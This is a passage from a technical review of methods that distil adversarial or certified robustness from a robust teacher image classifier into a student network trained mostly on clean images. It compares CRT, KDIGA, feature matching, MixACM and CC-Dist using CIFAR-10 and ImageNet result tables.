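The teacher was a ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10 with SmoothMix, a slower method that does use adversarial directions. The table compares training each student with CRT, with SmoothMix, and on noisy images with true labels and no teacher. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. All models use σ = 0.25.

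| Network | Training | Radius 0 (%) | 0.25 (%) | 0.50 (%) | 0.75 (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 (teacher) | SmoothMix | 76.89 | 68.25 | 57.42 | 46.26 | 18.98 |
| ResNeXt29 | Noise, true labels | 79.71 | 66.06 | 48.67 | 31.09 | 4.55 |
| ResNeXt29 | SmoothMix | 75.98 | 65.40 | 53.78 | 41.03 | 45.21 |
| ResNeXt29 | CRT | 77.57 | 69.00 | 58.31 | 47.16 | 4.80 |
| DLA | Noise, true labels | 81.30 | 69.53 | 54.48 | 37.81 | 3.08 |
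| DLA | SmoothMix | 77.72 | 68.53 | 57.69 | 45.56 | 35.60 |
| DLA | CRT | 77.31 | 68.91 | 58.26 | 46.34 | 3.46 |
| RegNetX | Noise, true labels | 80.53 | 67.05 | 50.32 | 32.72 | 3.05 |
| RegNetX | SmoothMix | 76.48 | 66.79 | 56.36 | 44.47 | 15.39 |
| RegNetX | CRT | 77.89 | 69.57 | 59.36 | 47.28 | 3.44 |

All three students matched or slightly exceeded their teacher at every radius, and CRT was about eight times faster than SmoothMix on average, not counting the 19 hours spent training the teacher. In the rows without a teacher, noise alone gave almost the same certified accuracy at radius 0.25. At 0.75, the teacher added 9 to 16 points for less than half an hour of extra training. Without a large teacher, Vaishnavi and colleagues first trained a small ResNet20. The whole process for a ResNet110 then took 10.07 hours instead of 18.98, with a slightly smaller average certified radius (0.540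 against 0.550).

CRT succeeds where clean-only distillation often fails because the certificate depends only on the network's predictions on noisy images, and the student learns to match its teacher on those images. The underlying network need not resist adversarial perturbations. The certified radii are also small. The largest in the table is 0.75, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm more than twice as large.

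Vaishnavi and colleagues also tried a ResNeXt teacher trained with CROWN-IBP, which proves robustness differently, by bounding a network's outputs over the whole ball. This teacher passed on much less robustness. Its smoothed version had an average certified radius of only 0.064, and its student's was 0.065. In their ImageNet experiment with σ = 0.5, a smaller teacher limited what a larger student could learn. A ResNet50 distilled from a ResNet18 had an average radius of 0.661, close to its teacher's 0.653, while a ResNet50 trained directly with SmoothMix reached 0.799.

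### Matching the teacher's input gradients

Shao and colleagues compared the slopes directly. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), adds one term to the usual loss:

λ₁ · CE(S(x), y) + λ₂ · t² · KL(Sᵗ(x), Tᵗ(x)) + λ₃ · ‖∇ₓCE(S(x), y) − ∇ₓCE(T(x), y)‖₂

They set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.5 and the temperature t to 1. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the clean images through both networks and compute the distillation loss.
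2. Compute each network's cross-entropy loss with the true label.
3. Differentiate each of those losses with respect to the pixels, which gives one input gradient per network.
4. Add λ₃ times the distance between the two gradients to the loss.
5. Update the student's weights. This requires differentiating through the student's input gradient, so the step involves second derivatives.

The last step makes training more expensive than plain distillation, but there is no inner search for a perturbation.

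Their Proposition 1 states that if the teacher keeps its answer within a radius of each image, a student trained with KDIGA does too. This assumes that the student's loss is zero on every image in the dataset and that both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. The two networks then have equal outputs and equal slopes at each image x, so they are the same linear function in the whole region around it and give the same answers there.

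The argument works if the student matches the teacher's full Jacobian, but KDIGA matches only the gradient of the loss. That gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logits:

∇ₓCE(S(x), y) = Σᵢ (Pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∇ₓSᵢ(x)

Here Sᵢ is the student's logit for class i, Pᵢ its probability for that class, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Different slopes can give the same weighted sum. Suppose both networks give three classes the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The weights Pᵢ − yᵢ are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the student's second logit has the teacher's gradient plus some vector v, and its third logit has the teacher's gradient minus v, the changes cancel and the KDIGA penalty is zero. But a small step along v raises the student's second logit, and if v is long enough the student changes its answer while the teacher doesn't. This cannot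 happen with two classes, because the loss gradient then determines the slope of the gap between the two logits.

The perfect-student assumption has a further problem. The cross-entropy with the true label is zero only if the student gives the correct class a probability of 1. All the weights in the sum are then zero, which makes the loss gradient zero whatever the slopes of the logits, so a student that met the assumption exactly would learn nothing from the gradient term. The proposition is better read as a reason to match slopes than as a guarantee for KDIGA.

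### How robust the students became

On CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues used the same TRADES WideResNet teacher and MobileNetV2 student as in their plain distillation experiment. The attack was 20-step PGD.

| Training of the MobileNetV2 | Clean (%) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clean-only distillation | 92.56 | 42.74 | 24.63 | 12.55 | 5.97 |
| KDIGA | 93.03 | 60.68 | 44.49 | 30.16 | 17.81 |
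| Adversarial distillation | 91.65 | 80.35 | 68.34 | 49.49 | 20.73 |
| Adversarial distillation with gradient matching | 92.22 | 83.29 | 71.76 | 53.46 | 25.85 |

Matching gradients tripled robust accuracy at 8/255 without reducing clean accuracy, but the KDIGA student kept only 31% of its teacher's 56.68% robust accuracy. It came close to adversarial distillation at 8/255 but was about 20 points behind at the smaller radii. The KDIGA and adversarially distilled students had nearly the same gradient gap to the teacher (0.587 and 0.569), but the KDIGA student's loss departed from a straight line almost twice as much at 4/255. Matching the teacher's gradient at the clean image therefore left errors further out in the ball, as the bound in the previous section allows.

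The gain looks smaller next to the 2019 experiments. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a MobileNetV2 from only the clean outputs of a similar TRADES teacher. It reached 21.69% robust accuracy, more than the KDIGA student, although its clean accuracy was lower (85.6%). It was trained without true labels, while KDIGA gave them half the weight. Shao and colleagues note that adversarial distillation is more robust without the true labels, but they kept the equal weights in all their experiments to preserve clean accuracy. It is unclear how much KDIGA would add without true labels (α = 1).

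The ImageNet experiment is a stronger test because it includes AutoAttack. Shao and colleagues distilled the adversarially trained ResNet50 into a ResNet18 and attacked 1,000 test images at radii given on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Radius | Teacher, PGD (%) | Student, PGD (%) | Teacher, AutoAttack (%) | Student, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 45.9 |
| 0.003 | 59.4 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 31.9 |
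| 0.005 | 57.2 | 26.5 | 35.0 | 19.1 |
| 0.01 | 49.0 | 9.2 | 30.0 | 3.9 |

Under PGD at a radius of 0.003, the student reaches 37.5% accuracy, against 1.5% for plain distillation. Most of this improvement remains under AutoAttack, so gradient masking does not explain it. But the radii are small. The teacher trained at 4/255, or about 0.016, and even 0.01 is only about 2.5 steps of an 8-bit pixel value. At a radius of 0.01, the student kept 13% of its teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was also lower than that of an ordinary ResNet18, at 54.2% against 68.7%.

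Larger students did only slightly better. Under PGD at 0.01, a ResNet101 reached 12.7% accuracy, compared with 9.2% for the ResNet18. A ResNet50 student reached 12.4% against the teacher's 49.0%, even though it shared the teacher's architecture and so could in principle have copied it exactly. Limited capacity therefore explains little of the lost robustness at this radius.

### Smoothing or transmission

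The gradient penalty could also make a student more robust by making it smoother, even if the teacher was trained without adversarial examples. The size of the student's gradient is at most the size of the teacher's plus the size of the difference between them. The teacher's loss gradients are small on images that it classifies correctly and with confidence, so reducing the difference forces the student's gradients to be small there too.

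Shao and colleagues also ran KDIGA with vision transformers that had no adversarial training. The table shows results for ResNet18 students on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

| Teacher | Teacher at 0.003 (%) | Student, clean (%) | Student at 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 42.5 | 54.2 | 45.9 | 31.9 | 19.1 | 3.9 |
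| ViT-S/16, ordinary training | 6.0 | 60.0 | 47.2 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| DeiT-S/16, ordinary training | 0.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 23.7 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

At a radius of 0.001, the transformers' students were slightly more robust than the student of the adversarially trained teacher. At 0.003, they reached about three-quarters of that student's accuracy, and both were far more robust than their own teachers. Most of the gain at these radii therefore did not require a robust teacher. At 0.005, the transformers' students reached about half of that student's accuracy or less, and at 0.01 they had almost none. The robust teacher made a clear difference at these two larger radii, but even its student was weak.

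The DeiT teacher scored 48.9% under PGD at 0.001 and 0.4% under AutoAttack. This gap is unusually large, so one of the two figures may be wrong. The ViT-S/16 teacher's results support the same conclusion without this problem.

*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) takes the opposite view of derivative matching. It trains networks to match a target function's derivatives as well as its values. According to the paper, this adds information to the training set because the network matches the target's smoothness instead of looking for the simplest function. That is true if the student matches the derivatives closely, but with an imperfect match it may mostly learn that the gradients should be small. Shao and colleagues did not include a control with the teacher's gradient replaced by zero, which would measure the effect of smoothing alone.

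### Gradients from a teacher trained on other images

The earlier paper *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) transferred robustness between different datasets. The teacher was a network adversarially trained on one dataset, with only its last layer retrained on clean images from the target dataset. The student trained on the target's clean images with three loss terms: cross-entropy with the true labels, the squared distance between the two networks' input gradients, and a discriminator loss. The discriminator is a small extra network that learns to distinguish the teacher's gradients from the student's, while the student learns to make them indistinguishable.

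The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as the number of PGD steps rises. The students and the adversarially trained network were WideResNets. Most of the students learned from a teacher first trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. These students differ only in how Chan and colleagues fitted the CIFAR-10 images to the teacher's larger input.

| Model | Clean (%) | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
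|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 87.25 | 55.5 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| Teacher from Tiny-ImageNet, last layer retrained | 77.2 | 33.9 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| Student, images enlarged | 88.7 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Student, images padded at random positions | 88.3 | 43.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Student, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2 | 58.8 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
| Student of a teacher from MNIST | 93.6 | 63.6 | 43.5 | not reported |

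The best student came within about 2 points of adversarial training under 100-step PGD and was nearly twice as robust as its teacher. This is much better than KDIGA's 17.81% on the same dataset, but the network was also much larger. The evidence also has clear weaknesses. The student with the learned filter looked the most robust of the Tiny-ImageNet students after 5 steps but was the least robust after 100, so the short attack greatly overstated its robustness. The MNIST teacher's student fell by 20 points between 5 and 20 steps, and there is no result for a longer attack. The student with random padding scored 35.8% under the one-step fast gradient sign method and 37.6% under 100-step PGD. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack being more effective than an iterative one as a symptom of gradient masking. Chan and colleagues did not use a gradient-free attack, so the figures may be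 too high even for the models that look stable.

The MNIST case is also hard to explain as inherited robustness. The teacher, a small network trained on handwritten digits, classified only 33.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.12% under 20-step PGD. Its student reached 43.5%. If that figure held under a stronger attack, the student's robustness would have to come from some general property of the gradients, such as their smoothness, rather than from anything the teacher had learned about the images.

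An experiment on CIFAR-100, with a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, compared two gradient terms, a squared distance that matches gradients directly and a discriminator. With both terms, the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 21.7%. It fell to 16.0% without the squared distance and to 3.9% without the discriminator, so direct matching did little by itself, at least at the weight used here. Clean accuracy rose from 62.4% with both terms to 78.4% without the discriminator. An epoch took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for adversarial training with 7-step PGD.

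*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) also reports that matching gradients directly is ineffective, and instead matches them indirectly, without computing them. The method relies on adversarially trained networks being nearly linear around each image, so that a first-order expansion describes them well. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the part of the response that the expansion misses grew steadily during ordinary training but stayed small during adversarial training and adversarial distillation. This is a difficulty for any method that matches gradients on clean images alone. The teacher's gradient at an image describes its behaviour throughout the ball well, but the student's does not unless something else in its training also keeps it close to linear.

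## Matching the teacher's internal features on clean images

In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet18, the penultimate layer produces a vector h of 512 features per image. The ten logits are W·h + b, where W is a 10 × 512 weight matrix and b is a bias vector. Any change to h that W maps to zero leaves the logits unchanged, and such changes span at least 502 of the 512 dimensions. A student can therefore reproduce a robust teacher's outputs from very different features, including fragile ones. Training the student to match the teacher's features removes much of this freedom and still requires no adversarial examples.

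### Robust Representation Matching

Vaishnavi and colleagues start from the view of Ilyas and colleagues that an adversarially trained network relies on robust features. In their method, Robust Representation Matching, the student minimises:

λ · CE(S(x), y) + D(g_S(x), g_T(x))

Here g_S and g_T are the penultimate-layer features of the student and the teacher, and x is a clean image. D measures how far apart the features are. On CIFAR-10 it uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. Training works as follows:

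1. Train the teacher adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Start the student from random weights.
3. Run each batch of clean images through both networks and compute D.
4. Compute the student's cross-entropy with the true labels, multiply it by λ and add it to D.
5. Update the student's weights.

Compared with ordinary training, this adds only one forward pass through the teacher. The two networks can have different architectures. If their penultimate layers differ in width, an additional fully connected layer in the wider network reduces its features to the narrower network's width.

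The weight λ can't be zero, because D doesn't depend on the student's last layer and so can't train it. Vaishnavi and colleagues varied λ for two ResNet50 students. Robust accuracy stayed nearly flat for λ between 0.00005 and 0.01. Above that range, the students learned more from the true labels and became less robust. Below it, they classified even clean images poorly. With output distillation, the 2019 student lost 10 points when the true labels got 1% of the weight, but here λ could vary 200-fold with little effect. The two weights are on different scales, so the comparison is loose. But once D has largely fixed the features, the true labels probably do little more than train the last layer.

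The main experiment trained ResNet50 students on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two teachers were a ResNet18 and a VGG11, an older and simpler convolutional network. The attack, run with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, was AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, the first of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| Training of the ResNet50 | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Minutes | Minutes including the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
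| Adversarial training | 85.50 | 48.38 | 1,808 | – |
| Adversarial training with speed-ups | 83.73 | 50.47 | 193 | – |
| "Free" adversarial training | 77.74 | 45.20 | 58 | – |
| Feature matching, VGG11 teacher | 76.17 | 49.30 | 30 | 58 |
| Feature matching, ResNet18 teacher | 80.32 | 48.67 | 32 | 92 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues report an average speed-up of about 58 times over adversarial training. Most of that comes from lower-precision arithmetic and a shorter training schedule, which were used for the student but not for the baseline in the first row. The second row is a fairer baseline, and feature matching was about 6 times faster than that, or 2 to 3 times faster with the teacher's training included.

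The ResNet18 teacher had 51.30% robust accuracy under a slightly weaker version of the same attack, so its student kept about 95% of the teacher's robustness. The VGG11 teacher had 44.11%, and its student was 5 points more robust. A larger student can exceed its teacher if it makes better use of the same features, but the attack may also have missed some weaknesses. Cosine similarity does not constrain the length of the feature vector, or therefore the size of the logits, and large logits can mislead a cross-entropy attack. Vaishnavi and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack, which includes three other attacks that would have exposed this problem.

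Their second dataset was Restricted-ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The teacher was AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with 75.24% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3. A ResNet50 student reached 67.90% and a VGG16 student 73.30%, which are 90% and 97% of the teacher's robust accuracy. Both larger networks did better with adversarial training (84.36% and 80.91%), but that took 254 hours for the ResNet50, compared with 47 hours for feature matching, including training the teacher.

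### Features and outputs in the same experiment

Vaishnavi and colleagues also distilled the outputs of robust teachers into the same ResNet50, with α = 1 and a temperature of 30. This gives the most direct comparison between matching outputs and matching internal features on clean images. The attack was AutoPGD at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Teacher | Matching outputs: clean (%) | Robust (%) | Matching features: clean (%) | Robust (%) |
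|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 80.12 | 20.89 | 78.53 | 47.24 |
| ResNet18 | 83.72 | 2.83 | 80.80 | 46.18 |

A ResNet50 trained adversarially scored 48.49%, so the students that matched features came within about 2 points of it.

The low figures for output matching depend on the temperature used in the attack. Vaishnavi and colleagues found substantial robustness under an ordinary attack at temperature 1, much as Goldblum and colleagues had, but robust accuracy fell sharply when they computed the attack's gradients at temperature 30. They attributed the earlier result to gradient masking in the student, as in defensive distillation.

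The rerun shows that masking can inflate the apparent robustness of an output-distilled student, but not that it did so in 2019, because the teachers were trained differently. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained the teacher as well as the student at temperature 30, which inflates the teacher's logits, and a student that matches such a teacher inherits the large logits. Goldblum and colleagues trained their teachers without a temperature.

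With output matching, the student of the more accurate ResNet18 kept far less robustness than the student of the VGG11, much like the weak transfer from WideResNets in the 2019 experiments. With feature matching, the choice of teacher made a difference of only 1 point. This pattern fits an explanation that Vaishnavi and colleagues had also proposed, that an accurate teacher's outputs are close to true labels.

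Feature matching has a weakness of its own, which appeared when the teacher was the larger network. A ResNet50 teacher with 48.65% robust accuracy produced the following students at the same ℓ2 radius:

| Student | Robust accuracy (%) | Share of the teacher's kept (%) | Same network, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 47.54 | 98 | 48.65 |
| ResNet18 | 40.56 | 83 | 48.99 |
| VGG19 | 28.03 | 58 | 45.52 |
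| VGG11 | 23.74 | 49 | 46.08 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that simpler networks have trouble learning a complex network's features. The last column shows a more specific problem. A VGG11 can be robust, and its features were good enough to make a ResNet50 robust, so its only difficulty was in computing the ResNet50's features. This makes the method better suited to its original purpose, training a large network from a small robust one with less compute, than to compression.

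### Activated channel maps and mixup

*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) matched features at several depths instead of one, but summarised each layer first. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels, each responding to a particular kind of pattern in the image. Earlier research found that adversarial examples often activate channels that clean images rarely activate, and that adversarial training makes the two sets of activations more alike. A robust teacher's channel activations might therefore show a student which patterns to rely on.

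To build an activated channel map, the method takes the largest value in each channel, which gives one number per channel, and divides the resulting vector by its length. If aᵀ and aˢ are the teacher's and student's vectors at the end of one block of layers, the loss for that block is:

‖ aᵀ/‖aᵀ‖ − aˢ/‖aˢ‖ ‖²

MixACM sums this expression over all blocks. The expression equals 2 − 2·cos(aᵀ, aˢ), so at any one layer it measures the same thing as the cosine similarity in Robust Representation Matching. But MixACM uses the maximum of each channel, whereas a ResNet's penultimate features are the averages of the last block's channels. When the teacher and student have different numbers of channels, a pooling step resizes the teacher's map.

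The "Mix" in the name stands for mixup, an augmentation that blends two training images and their labels in the same random proportion, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 truck". Like flips and crops, these blends count as clean inputs. Awais and colleagues prove that the student's adversarial loss, plus a multiple of its adversarial loss against the teacher's outputs, is at most the same sum computed on mixup examples. The proof covers only two classes and fully connected networks, under further assumptions, so it motivates the method but guarantees nothing about a ten-class convolutional network. In practice, mixup gives the student many new inputs on which to match its teacher.

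The complete loss has three parts: cross-entropy on the mixed labels, divergence from the teacher's soft labels at temperature 10, and the channel-map loss. The first two split the label weight 5% to 95%, and the third has a weight of 2,000 or 5,000.

### Results under AutoAttack

The CIFAR-10 teacher was a robust WideResNet-28-10, where the first number is the depth and the second a width multiplier. The students in the table are WideResNet-34-10s, and the radius is 8/255. Each MixACM figure is an average over five runs.

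| Training | Clean (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| Clean-only output distillation | 89.38 | 0.21 | 0 |
| MixACM without mixup | 91.17 | 49.53 | 47.38 |
| MixACM | 90.76 | 56.65 | 53.93 |

MixACM was as robust as TRADES and almost 6 points more accurate on clean images. Its accuracy was only 2.7 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, about the same gap as for networks trained on attacked images. A smaller student, WideResNet-16-10, scored 60.20% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 43.73% under the version of PGD that resists rescaled logits. With gradient masking, the gradient-free attack would often have been the stronger of the two. The same student scored 43.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.51% for the same network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100,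 the corresponding figures were 22.02% and 21.94%.

This is the strongest evidence that a student can become robust from clean images alone. Awais and colleagues do not report the teacher's robust accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the teacher's robustness the student kept. The student trained on the same teacher's outputs is another case where clean-only distillation from a large WideResNet failed almost completely.

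On ImageNet, a ResNet50 student of an adversarially trained ResNet50 reached 59.64% clean accuracy. Under 100-step PGD, it scored 45.92% at 2/255 and 31.39% at 4/255. Stronger augmentation raised all three figures by 2 to 3 percentage points. Two fast forms of adversarial training scored about 43% at 2/255 and 30% to 32% at 4/255. Awais and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the ImageNet models, so the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high.

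### Which part of MixACM transfers robustness

An ablation on CIFAR-10 removed the parts of the method one by one. The robust accuracies are for PGD at 8/255.

| Student matches | Mixup | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel maps and soft labels | Yes | 90.76 | 56.65 |
| Channel maps | Yes | 92.50 | 52.29 |
| Channel maps and soft labels | No | 91.17 | 49.53 |
| Channel maps | No | 92.87 | 48.38 |
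| Soft labels | No | 89.38 | 0.21 |

Matching the channel maps contributed most to the student's score, which reached 48.38% with neither mixup nor soft labels. Adding mixup raised the score by 4 points, adding soft labels raised it by 1, and adding both raised it by 8. The table has no student trained with mixup and soft labels but no channel maps, so it leaves open whether mixup could make output distillation work. The closest test is a separate run in which Awais and colleagues kept mixup and soft labels but matched only the first layer's channel map, and that student scored 0.31%.

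The later layers matter, and the middle ones matter most. Matching only the third of the four blocks gave 39.37%, matching only the last gave 33.13%, and matching both gave 52.79%. In Robust Representation Matching, by contrast, matching the last layer alone was nearly enough. The two studies used different teachers, student networks, loss weights and channel summaries (average or maximum), so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

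Awais and colleagues also compared matching channel maps with matching all the activations directly. The two methods did about equally well when student and teacher had similar shapes (56.65% with channel maps and 56.12% with direct matching). Channel maps did about 4 points better when the student was half as wide as the teacher (48.75% and 44.95%), and about 5 points better when it was both shallower and narrower (47.18% and 41.90%). Apparently, a smaller student can match a coarse summary of the activations more easily than every detail.

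In a transfer experiment, the teacher trained on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and the student trained on CIFAR-100. Their classes differed, so the student could not use the teacher's soft labels. It reached 24.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 65.69% on clean images, compared with 23.50% and 60.40% for adversarial training. The teacher's features evidently contain information that is useful beyond the classes it trained on.

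Every CIFAR student in the study was a WideResNet with the same activation function as its teacher, so the method has been tested on easier transfers between architectures than Robust Representation Matching has. Awais and colleagues varied the student's depth and width but kept the WideResNet-28-10 teacher. The robust accuracies below are for 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Student | Weights, share of the teacher's (%) | MixACM (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
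|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 | 54.05 | 49.23 |
| WideResNet-28-5 | 25 | 48.75 | 47.74 |
| WideResNet-16-5 | 12 | 36.95 | 48.11 |
| WideResNet-10-10 | 20 | 6.54 | 44.41 |
| WideResNet-28-1 | 1 | 8.67 | 48.27 |

A very shallow student failed even though it had more weights than the WideResNet-16-5, and a very narrow one failed despite having the teacher's full depth. Adversarial training made both robust. As with the VGG11 student, the obstacle was reproducing this particular teacher's features, which adversarial training does not require because it lets a network find its own robust features.

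### Clean features as a target for certified training

Neither study trained a student on the features of an ordinary, non-robust teacher, so some of the gain could come from feature matching itself, just as matching the gradients of ordinary transformers made students more robust at small radii. De Palma (2026) ran this control in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, but the student was also trained with perturbations.

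CC-Dist is a form of certified training. Part of its loss comes from interval bound propagation, which passes the ball of perturbed images through the network as a box and calculates the worst outputs the box allows. CC-Dist blends these bounds with the student's outputs on attacked images. It also adds a distillation term that pulls the student's penultimate features, blended in the same way, towards the teacher's features on the *clean* image. Teacher and student are both seven-layer convolutional networks, and the teacher is adversarially trained.

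On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six runs, distillation raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%, AutoAttack accuracy from 69.03% to 70.62%, and certified accuracy (here proved by a verifier, without random noise) from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 only clean accuracy improved clearly. The teachers' features helped even though a verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of test images with the 2/255 teacher and for none with the 8/255 teacher.

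De Palma then varied the distillation term at 2/255, with one run for each setting.

| Distillation term | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.51 | 63.50 |
| Robust teacher, its clean features | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| Ordinary teacher, its clean features | 81.48 | 62.52 |
| Robust teacher, its features on attacked images | 81.39 | 64.15 |
| Robust teacher, clean features of both networks | 81.52 | 64.50 |
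| Robust teacher, logits instead of features | 80.61 | 63.65 |

The ordinary teacher improved clean accuracy as much as the robust one, but it lowered certified accuracy below that of a student with no teacher. The 2-point gap between the two teachers is large compared with the variation between repeated runs, so the robust teacher's features must contain something useful that ordinary features lack.

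The evidence for using the teacher's clean features rather than its features on attacked images is weaker. The gap was under half a point, which could be chance, and at 8/255 the attacked features gave slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower certified accuracy. The fifth row is more informative for clean-only training because its distillation term compares the two networks only on clean images, and it worked as well as the full version. The student's classification loss still used attacked images and interval bounds, so these results support clean features as a target but do not show that clean training is enough.

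Melis and colleagues dispute the last row. They retrained CC-Dist, which matches features, and their own method, which matches outputs, with the same teacher and code. At 2/255, matching outputs gave higher certified accuracy (65.20% against 59.80%), while matching features gave higher clean accuracy (81.04% against 79.21%) and higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%). Their certified accuracy for CC-Dist is almost 5 points below De Palma's, which they attribute partly to the teacher and to tuning. Matching outputs also did better at 8/255 in a separate run, where they dropped the interval bounds and trained on attacked images. Matching features has a clear advantage only when the student sees no attacked images.

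### Why features might do better than probabilities

One possible reason is that features constrain the student more than outputs do. On the CIFAR-10 training images, the student has 25.6 million penultimate features to match instead of 500,000 teacher outputs, and far fewer students fit them. That is more than twice the number of weights in a ResNet18. Another possible reason is that features do not saturate, so they still differ between images of cats even when a confident teacher's probabilities are close to hard labels.

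The linear example from earlier shows that matching more features does not help by itself. Suppose its teacher had 512 internal features, all multiples of the robust input x₁. A linear student that learned them by gradient descent from zero would spread each one over x₁ and the 100 weak inputs, as it did with the single output. With the teacher's last layer on top, it would have the same weights as before and fail under the same attack. Matching more features helps only if they vary in different ways across the training images, so that fragile patterns cannot reproduce all of them at once. Real photographs probably provide some of this variety, but nobody has measured how much.

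These explanations predict different results, and a few clean-only runs with one teacher and one student architecture could separate them, all tested with AutoAttack:

- Match probabilities, logits, and then the penultimate features after a fixed random projection down to 10, 50 and 200 numbers. If the amount of information matters, robustness should rise with the size of the projection. If saturation is the problem, logits or ten projected features should already do much better than probabilities.
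- Repeat the comparison with the teacher from an early epoch, when it is still unsure about its training images, as Seguin and colleagues did for outputs. If near-certain labels cause the loss, features should have a smaller advantage over outputs with the early teacher.
- Train students on the features of an ordinary teacher. Any robustness they gain would come from feature matching itself and would have to be subtracted from the results of Vaishnavi and colleagues and of Awais and colleagues.

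## Training images rebuilt from a robust model's features

Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network's features only once, to rebuild the training images. They then trained a new network on only those images with hard labels, so anything it learned from the robust network had to come from the images. Feature matching instead runs the robust teacher alongside the student at every training step.

The paper describes the experiment as a form of distillation, but its purpose was to find out whether adversarial vulnerability comes only from the training procedure or also from the data, not to save computation. If ordinary training on the altered images produces a robust network, the procedure can't be the whole cause.

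### How the images are built

For two classes with labels y = ±1, the aim is a new set of images xᵣ in which every feature f satisfies:

E[ f(xᵣ) · y ] = E[ f(x) · y ] if the robust network uses f, and 0 otherwise

A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, and the average of f · y measures how well that number predicts the label y. In the new set, the features that the robust network uses should predict the label as well as they did in the original set, and no other feature should predict it.

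The robust network was a ResNet50, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues took the activations of its penultimate layer, g(x), as the features it uses. For each training image x with label y, the procedure is:

1. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class, as the starting point for xᵣ.
2. Compute the distance ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂ between the two images' features, and its gradient with respect to the pixels of xᵣ.
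3. Move xᵣ a distance of 0.1 in the direction that reduces the feature distance, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 steps in all, then store xᵣ with the label y.

Starting from a random image should remove the fragile patterns. If the target is a ship and the starting image is a frog, any pattern that the descent doesn't change still comes from the frog. Over the whole set, these leftover patterns come from all ten classes at random, so they carry no information about the label. The network's robustness matters because its features hardly respond to small changes. To match the ship's features, the descent has to alter the frog until it also looks like a ship to a person. With an ordinary network, a faint change to the frog would be enough to match them.

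The linear example from earlier shows the idea at work. Its teacher uses only x₁, and each of the 100 weak features equals 0.1y. To rebuild an input with label y, start from an input with a random label y₀. The descent changes only x₁, because the teacher does not respond to anything else, and it ends at:

xᵣ = (y, 0.1y₀, …, 0.1y₀)

The weak features now follow y₀, which is independent of y. If the student learns to output 2y, as the teacher does, its average squared error is:

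(w₁ − 2)² + (0.1 · (w₂ + … + w₁₀₁))²

Gradient descent from zero raises w₁ to 2. The other weights have zero gradient and stay at zero, so the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. Under an attack of 0.2 per feature, its margin is 1.6, compared with −0.2 for the student trained on the original inputs.

Robust and fragile patterns do not separate this cleanly in photographs, because every pixel affects both. The construction assumes that the descent leaves unchanged every feature it does not optimise, but Ilyas and colleagues could not enforce this because they could only measure the features of their own network. While the descent adds the robust features of a ship to the frog image, it may also add faint patterns that occur with ships, and the student can learn those.

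### The 2019 results

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the rebuilt images with flips, crops and weight decay, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set. They also built a second set of images by starting from random noise instead of a training image, with 10,000 descent steps per image. As a control, they repeated both constructions with the features of an ordinary, non-robust network. The table gives accuracy under PGD at two ℓ2 radii.

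| Training images | Clean (%) | ℓ2 radius 0.25 (%) | ℓ2 radius 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
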